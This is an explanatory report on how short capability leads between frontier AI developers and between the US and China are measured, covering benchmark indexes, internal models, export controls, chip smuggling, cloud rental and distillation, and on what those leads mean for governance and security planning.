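# Short Capability Leads Between Frontier AI Developers: Effects on Governance and Security Planning

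## What a capability lead is and why its length matters

A frontier AI developer is a company or state programme that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek and the makers of the Qwen and Kimi models, all in China, follow them. The group is small. A memo by Third Way, a US think tank, counted seven frontier models at the time of publication, but any such list soon goes out of date because the frontier keeps moving.

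A capability lead is the head start that one developer or country has over another. Today's leads last months. Their length matters because a safety test or a new law also takes months and a treaty can take years, so whether a lead is long enough depends on what someone hopes to do with it.

### How developers build a model, and why the best may stay inside

Building a frontier model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model. In pre-training, they run it through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network act on one another. Post-training then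 refines the weights, often by rewarding good outputs. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. The developer may publish the weights for download (an open-weight release), keep them on servers it controls and sell access (a closed release), or use the model only in-house.

Developers keep most models in-house for some time before releasing them. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI has said it spent those months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement.

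Developers also have reasons other than safety to delay a release. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) lists the work a release requires: safeguards, interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in skills such as slide design that the developer's own researchers do not need. All of this slows work on the next model. Selling access also exposes a model to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the stronger one's outputs. A model that speeds up research is also worth more while rivals lack it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before general release, and that it had brought some plans forward by six months. His post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026),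 is a manager's impression of his own product, not a measurement.

Researchers disagree about how far companies will go in keeping their most capable models internal. Of the twenty interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public deployment. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting. Since then, the evidence that companies hold a large stock of unreleased models has grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they sell and that staff are debating whether to release them at all.

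### Gap, lead, catch-up time and response window

People use "lead" for several quantities that can come apart. An invented pair of developers shows how.

Suppose there are two AI developers, Aster and Birch. Aster's best model scores 159 on a capability index and Birch's scores 150, so the *capability gap* is nine points. Aster's models passed 150 six months ago, so its *lead* in calendar time is six months. The *catch-up time* is how long Birch would need to reach 159 if Aster stopped improving its models today.

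Birch could take about twelve months to catch up, even though closing a nine-point gap at its current rate of 1.5 points a month would take six. This would happen if only 0.3 of those points came from Birch's own research and the other 1.2 came from knowledge diffusion, the flow of methods and results from leader to follower through publications, hiring, distillation or theft. A follower can only learn what the leader already knows, so diffusion slows as the gap closes. If diffusion closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month, Birch is gaining only 0.9 points a month by the time it is 4.5 points behind. It closes the first half of the gap in a little under four months and the second half in more than eight. The two developers therefore have a gap of nine points, a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months.

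*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leader and a follower. In its main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If that follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months, because it no longer depends on diffusion and its own research keeps accelerating. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, and nobody has measured a real catch-up time. They do show that knowing a lead is six months long is not enough to estimate how long the leader could stop before being caught.

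How many months a gap in points represents depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, puts the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, which Epoch AI gives as the frontier's average pace since September 2024, eight points would be a lead of nearly seven months. When progress speeds up, the same gap in points represents fewer months, so a lead that stays constant in months is growing in points.

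The *response window* is the time an actor has to notice an advance, decide what to do and act before acting no longer helps. Its length depends on who is acting and why. If Aster and Birch both carry on as before, a government that wants to strengthen its networks before Birch matches Aster's current capabilities has about six months. For Aster's managers, who want to know how long they could halt training without losing first place, the window is twelve months.

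### Four leads that are easy to confuse

Leads between companies are the least stable. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 occasions since March 2023 on which the top score passed from one company to another. Leads between countries have been far steadier. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. An American company can therefore be barely ahead of a domestic rival while its country is half a year ahead. A rule that slowed all American developers equally would ease the competitive pressure among them but not the pressure from foreign developers.

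Countries also differ in how many developers could replace a leading one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If that is right, a planner could infer little about the national lead from the collapse of any one Chinese company.

The lead that closed models have over open-weight models matters most for misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer cannot recall open weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring. The length of this lead is therefore roughly how long a dangerous ability stays under a company's control.

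A developer's internal models can also be ahead of its released ones, and this lead distorts estimates of the other three because most comparisons use public models only. Suppose Aster holds each model for six months before release and Birch holds its own for one. If Aster's public lead is six months, its lead in models actually built is eleven months (six, plus Aster's six months of holding, minus Birch's one). If the holding times were swapped, that lead would be one month, but an outsider would see the same public record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes between a model that is only awaiting release and one that already does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or the evaluation of other models. Theft of either is a danger, but only the model in use also lengthens the lead. According to *Internal Deployment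 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), such internal use shapes what the public will get later, and when, without outside scrutiny.

### The basic sum

A response works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < response window.

Suppose a government needs two months to learn of a new capability, three to settle on a policy and four to carry it out, for a total of nine months. If it must finish before a rival reaches the leader's present level, it has as long as the lead lasts. With a 24-month lead, it finishes 15 months early. If the policy fails, it can repeat the whole cycle and still have six months left. With a six-month lead, it starts carrying out the policy only one month before the rival reaches that level, and it finishes three months late.

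With the long lead, the government can gather evidence for 15 months before it starts, but with the short one it must start three months before the advance happens, relying on a forecast. This worsens what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. A government in this position can prepare its decision in advance, speed up detection or try to lengthen the lead. All of these are hard for institutions built to deliberate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, compares such institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

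Whether a response is fast enough depends on which window it is measured against. In Gan's main scenario, a nine-month response is too slow for a six-month lead but fits within the 12 months that the follower needs to catch a halted leader. If the follower has equal compute, the window is 4.4 months, and the same response is again too slow.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Many analysts use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a leader would not slow down and use the time. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950. In the familiar story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells, a prosecutor offers a deal to two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

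Gan applies the game to two countries that each choose whether to pause or advance AI development. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and the second is country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both advance and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

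The numbers come from assumptions about value and risk. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4. Each gets half the control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances alone has an 80 percent chance of getting both survival and full control, worth 5 together, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the two values.

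Critics think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each side expects it of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that racing raises the risks, offers less than its supporters think and makes the opponent more likely to race. The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous it is to advance alone. If that chance of catastrophe in Gan's table rises from 20 to 35 percent, the lone racer's payoff drops from 3.2 to 2.45, just under the 2.5 for mutual restraint. Each side then does best to pause if the other pauses, but still does best to advance if the other advances. A fairly modest change in this probability, which nobody knows, therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into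 a trust dilemma.

The length of the lead matters because it affects the response window, the time A has to notice that B is cheating and respond. If A pauses and B secretly advances, A loses badly only if it finds out too late. If A notices in time and restarts, both return to a payoff of 1.0, and B has given up 2.5 and gained nothing. A long window therefore makes cheating a poor bet even with mediocre monitoring, while a short one has the opposite effect.

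### What a short lead could affect

Safety work competes most directly with speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that spending an extra year or two on making models reliable and controllable, before AI becomes critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A developer that leads by a few months cannot take even one extra year alone without giving up first place. A longer lead has mixed effects on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice but also accelerates the whole field.

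A short lead may leave legislators too little time to make rules, as in the calculation above, and a country that fears losing its lead may decline to impose rules on its own companies. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead partly because the leading countries can shape the norms for everyone else.

Writers disagree about whether a lead of months matters at all for growth and military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that every month of lead would matter for safety too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal edge in models becomes domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars, and how China would react to an American advantage large enough for domination.

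A capability lead can affect the risk of conflict. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may act before that happens, and a state whose rival is close has little time to check whether the rival is keeping a promise. In Gan's model, deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring when the follower has equal compute as when it has less, even if it starts six months behind in both cases.

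## How large the leads are and how they are measured

Two estimates from spring 2026 differ on how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from that April, trailed the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 2.2 months behind closed models, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Other estimates for the best Chinese models of 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is similar to the American lead over China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed.

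### From test scores to months

Testers run models on benchmarks, sets of tasks that someone can mark in a consistent way. The first step is to combine many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students who sat different exams. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the index gives each benchmark a difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. In symbols,

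expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to all the scores on record. A model can get a score without having taken every test.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 142, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 110, both with a slope of 0.1. The models should score 73 and 55 percent on the hard benchmark, and 98 and 96 percent on the easy one. The eight-point capability gap is the same in both cases, but a little noise could hide it on the easy benchmark.

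The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with the benchmarks and weights chosen by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the total, so scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability.

The next step is to find when the frontier first reached the follower's score and count the months until the follower did. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, a score of 157.3. That falls between two successive American records, 156.2 for GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the February model and 4.4 months counting from the March one. An analyst can also fit a trend line to each country's records and measure the gap in months between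 the lines. scaling01 gets 6.1 months that way. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single good release, which is an advantage if Kimi K3 was a fluke but a drawback if it was a real change of pace.

### What the two indexes show

| Follower and leader | Index | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | ECI | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
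| Open-weight models behind closed | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) behind closed | Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 behind American | ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 behind American | Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

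The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The gap between open and closed models has at times disappeared. Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on a par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The rise from three months to four is compatible with no change in the gap, because the earlier estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index also leaves the trend unclear. By yaroslavvb's count, the open-weight lag on that index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half months. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

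Individual readings also fluctuate because developers release models at intervals. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. The American frontier had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 7.1 months. The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July cut the lag to 4.4 months. The lag then grows by a month every month until the follower's next advance, so an average over many dates is more informative than a reading taken in the week of a launch.

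### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The same method gives even less stable results for companies. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic's best scored model was Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7 on the ECI. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March, which put Anthropic three months behind. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's error range for each score is about six points wide, so a difference of 0.8 is almost no evidence of which model is better. Each company released another strong model in July, and neither model beat Fable 5. Any lead that Anthropic or OpenAI had over the other that summer was too small to measure.

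Google held the record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, but as of 2 August 2026 its best score was 154.6, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. OpenAI had narrowly passed that score in December and clearly exceeded it in early February, so Google was roughly six to eight months behind. All of Google's scored releases since February were from its lighter Flash and Gemma lines, so some of this lag may reflect when Google chose to launch its larger models.

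By then Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored higher than any public model from Google, Meta or xAI. Based on public scores, only two American companies had a lead over China.

### Why an eight-point gap comes out at four months

Epoch AI put open-weight models eight ECI points and four months behind the frontier in early 2026, but these two figures don't seem consistent. At 15 points a year, an eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12). Using the frontier's measured pace of 14 points a year increases the mismatch, because the expected lag becomes about 6.9 months.

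Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times, each time from a new random sample of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can still qualify. When the rule requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

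On 28 May 2026, the last day of the study period, the stricter count and the simple conversion gave similar leads. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on the version of the index used for that study, and the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, the 7.8-point gap converts to 6.6 months. By the stricter count, the lead was 6.3 months, the time since Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to beat 151.6. A difference this small is to be expected because the frontier moves in jumps.

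Six months is therefore the better central estimate for that period, and four is closer to a lower bound. The lenient rule also makes the lead look shorter when data are poor, because a follower with fewer test results has a less certain score and so might have matched more of the older models.

### "Three percent behind" and "seven months behind"

Newspapers often report the AI gap between China and the United States as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before the summer of 2026, then was 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. The figure fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

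A 3 percent lead in score can correspond to a seven-month lead in time. On 17 November 2025, GPT-5 Pro had the highest score on the ECI, at 150.3. The best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 146.1, or 2.8 percent lower. OpenAI's o3 had passed 146.1 on 16 April, seven months earlier.

The percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. The ECI has no natural zero, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Subtracting 100 from every score would put the two models compared above about 8 percent apart without changing the gap in points or the lag in months. A larger percentage gap on another index can also go with a shorter lag. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 15 percent below Claude Fable 5's 60, but it was only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach its level.

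Percentages of correct answers have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 96 percent on three mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 averaged 98. Both models had nearly mastered those tests, so DeepSeek was only 2 percent behind on them, though it was eight months behind over the full set of tests.

Percentage leads from different series aren't comparable. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which China Daily cites, put the American lead at only 2.7 percent in March, during the period for which Bloomberg Intelligence reported an average above 10 percent. A fall within one series can indicate that the follower is gaining. Converting a percentage lead into months requires a dated record of the leader's past scores on the same tests.

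### Errors that make a lead look too short

Training a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or accidentally on the benchmark itself, can raise its score more than its usefulness. Private benchmarks limit this effect because outsiders can't see the questions. In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

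Those figures measure the time between the first closed model reaching a given score on a benchmark, say 40 percent, and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several such thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The comparison used about 110 of these intervals. On both public and private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, which is the opposite of the trend on the Artificial Analysis index.

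CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro similarly shows that the measured lead depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own selection, it performs like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 Pro did badly on the two of CAISI's nine benchmarks that were not public. It scored 44 percent on a test of translating software from one programming language to another, where Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 63 and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

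CAISI uses a method similar to the ECI's but simpler, in which each question has its own difficulty but all have the same slope. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about twelve times as high. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make it hard to attribute the eight-month gap to selective testing or a faulty set-up.

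Benchmarks selected by the developers themselves deserve more suspicion. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 covered vision and agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills, biology or the handling of long documents.

A follower's lag differs from skill to skill, so it matters which skills a benchmark set leaves out. Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, where users vote for the better of two answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, scaling01 found Kimi K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the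 UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found the model's cyber skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models. A government that wants to know how soon a rival will have a particular cyber capability will learn little from an overall index and even less from a popularity ranking.

Scores also leave out how much computation a model needs to reach them. scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same result. If so, a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of an equally capable model, and the practical lead would be longer than the index shows.

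### Errors that make a lead look too long

Other errors have the opposite effect and make the leads look larger than they are, and some of them affect the private tests most. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a poor set-up at the host can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have helped it cross thresholds early. Luck can add to the measured lead too, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true ability, and testers run more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances at a lucky score.

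Missing test results can make a lead look larger than it is. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that this had probably happened with the latest gap, because two strong open-weight models had not yet been run on enough tests to get a score.

NIST, which houses CAISI, describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI may therefore have an interest in finding American models ahead, much as DeepSeek has an interest in finding its own models level with them. Committing to a set of benchmarks in advance guards against choosing tests after seeing the results, but the set could still favour American models.

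Errors that make the lead look shorter seem more serious than those that make it look longer, at least for estimates based on public tests. Estimates from public and private benchmarks differ by around four months, and nobody has shown that faulty hosting or lucky first crossings cause errors nearly that large. Epoch AI names two likely biases in its 2026 estimate, training to public benchmarks and the absence of unreleased models, and expects both to make the gap look smaller than it is.

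### What internal models do to the count

Every lag so far is measured from a release date, which is a poor guide to when the developer first had the model. For example, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April for restricted use, and released the related Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview on the ECI, but scaling01 converted Anthropic's own index into an estimate of 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

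By public scores, Anthropic was three months behind OpenAI on 8 June. But Anthropic's staff may have had a model scoring about 161 since February, and OpenAI did not release a model at that level until 23 April. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead in the months when it seemed to be trailing, unless OpenAI had a similar model in-house. It is also unclear whether the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later tested and described.

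Kimi K3 scores 157.3, a level the public frontier passed on 5 March. Counting from the internal use of Mythos Preview instead lengthens the Chinese lag by only nine days. An unreleased model at the top immediately changes the gap in points, but it has little effect on the lag in time until the follower nears its level. When a Chinese model reaches 161, counting from February instead of 23 April will add almost two months to the lag.

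Chinese developers have unreleased models too, and these could cancel out some or all of the difference. The effect depends on which side holds its models back for longer, as the example of Aster and Birch showed. scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing before release, and this could add about a month to the true lead. That is a guess, and we don't know how long either side holds back most of its models.

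Hidden models have a larger effect on forecasts. By scaling01's trend line, Chinese models will reach a score of 161 in March 2027, eleven months (range roughly nine to fourteen) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is about twice the lag Kimi K3's score implied in July. The forecast estimates how long the leader's present level will stay out of reach, but it is not quite a catch-up time, because the trend line assumes the leader keeps advancing and the follower keeps learning from it.

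### The latest readings

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 disagree as much as the earlier ones. In October Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough. In November Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, that American companies led by six to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned on 27 November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and linked that risk to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

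Neither Zhang nor Wang shows a calculation, and the latest measurement based on dated ECI scores is from the summer. On 2 August, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model and the lag had risen slightly to 4.9 months. Earlier measurements give some support to both autumn ranges. Zhang's is close to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, and Wang's is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months and the stricter ECI measurements.

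Six to nine months is the better working assumption for security decisions because it agrees with the tests that developers had the least chance to prepare for, but planners would be unwise to count on all of it. Kimi K3 cut the measured lead by almost three months in one day, and nothing in the index beforehand had indicated that the drop was coming.

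## How followers catch up, and what export controls and security can do

A follower gains on a leader through its own research and through knowledge diffusion. Export controls target the research by limiting the follower's supply of chips, and security at the leading companies targets the diffusion. How much either can lengthen a lead depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from each source, which nobody has measured for China.

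### Chips and the follower's own research

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip.

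China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Google alone owned about 25 percent. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Export controls explain much of this difference. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer TSMC does. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory,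 the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

A developer short of chips can try to use the ones it has more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples from DeepSeek: MLA, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But finding such methods takes experiments, which account for most of the compute spending at AI companies, so a developer with more chips can search for more of these methods.

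### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is one of two channels that weaken export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false or failed cases and for undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles, giving about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI puts this share at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it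 could be 10 percent or 80 percent.

Some of the smuggling shows up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China.

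Chinese companies can, for the most part, legally rent the chips they need, because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. A Chinese company can therefore train a model in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

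Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about nine million. If China has about two million domestically, as the smuggling estimate implies, rented chips could increase its total by a third or more than quadruple it. Any statement about China's total compute is therefore uncertain, including the claim that the controls have kept it low.

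### One large project against a national total

A country's total AI compute is a poor guide to what any one developer can train. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

China's AI chips are scattered among companies and sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. A Chinese state programme could exceed that by gathering two-thirds of the country's chips, but it would have to take them from the companies now using them, and chips at scattered sites are hard to combine in a single training run. A government watching for a Chinese surge should look for large new sites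 and transfers of chips between companies, because China's share of the world's AI computing capacity could stay at 10 percent throughout.

Owning more compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. Google owned about five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined at the end of 2025, yet in August 2026 its best public model scored below Kimi K3. Google rents much of its compute to others, including Anthropic, and may have had better models it hadn't released. Even so, the comparison is evidence against predicting a lead from chip counts alone.

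### Published methods, open weights and hiring

A developer that publishes its methods saves followers the work of finding them. Open weights save even more work, because followers can start from a finished model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people who track Chinese AI, DeepSeek releases a base model not far from the frontier, and other Chinese developers close much of the remaining gap through post-training. If so, one release can move several followers forward at once.

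American companies can't close this route, because Chinese companies release the weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now use it too, building products on Chinese open models. Anthropic points out that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, so the route may narrow anyway.

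Hiring spreads unpublished ideas between developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a valuable research secret may be only a few sentences long. She added that researchers often carry such secrets to new employers, and sometimes to new countries. No good estimate exists of how many months of progress followers gain this way. Hiring probably matters most between American companies, whose staff can change employers without moving to another country. A leader could tell fewer of its staff about each method, but its researchers would then learn less from one another.

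### Distillation

The original form of distillation, from 2015, trained a "student" model to match the full set of probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigned to possible answers. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival today trains only on the text of the answers.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on the outputs of its Claude models, against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers. When Anthropic released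 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records.

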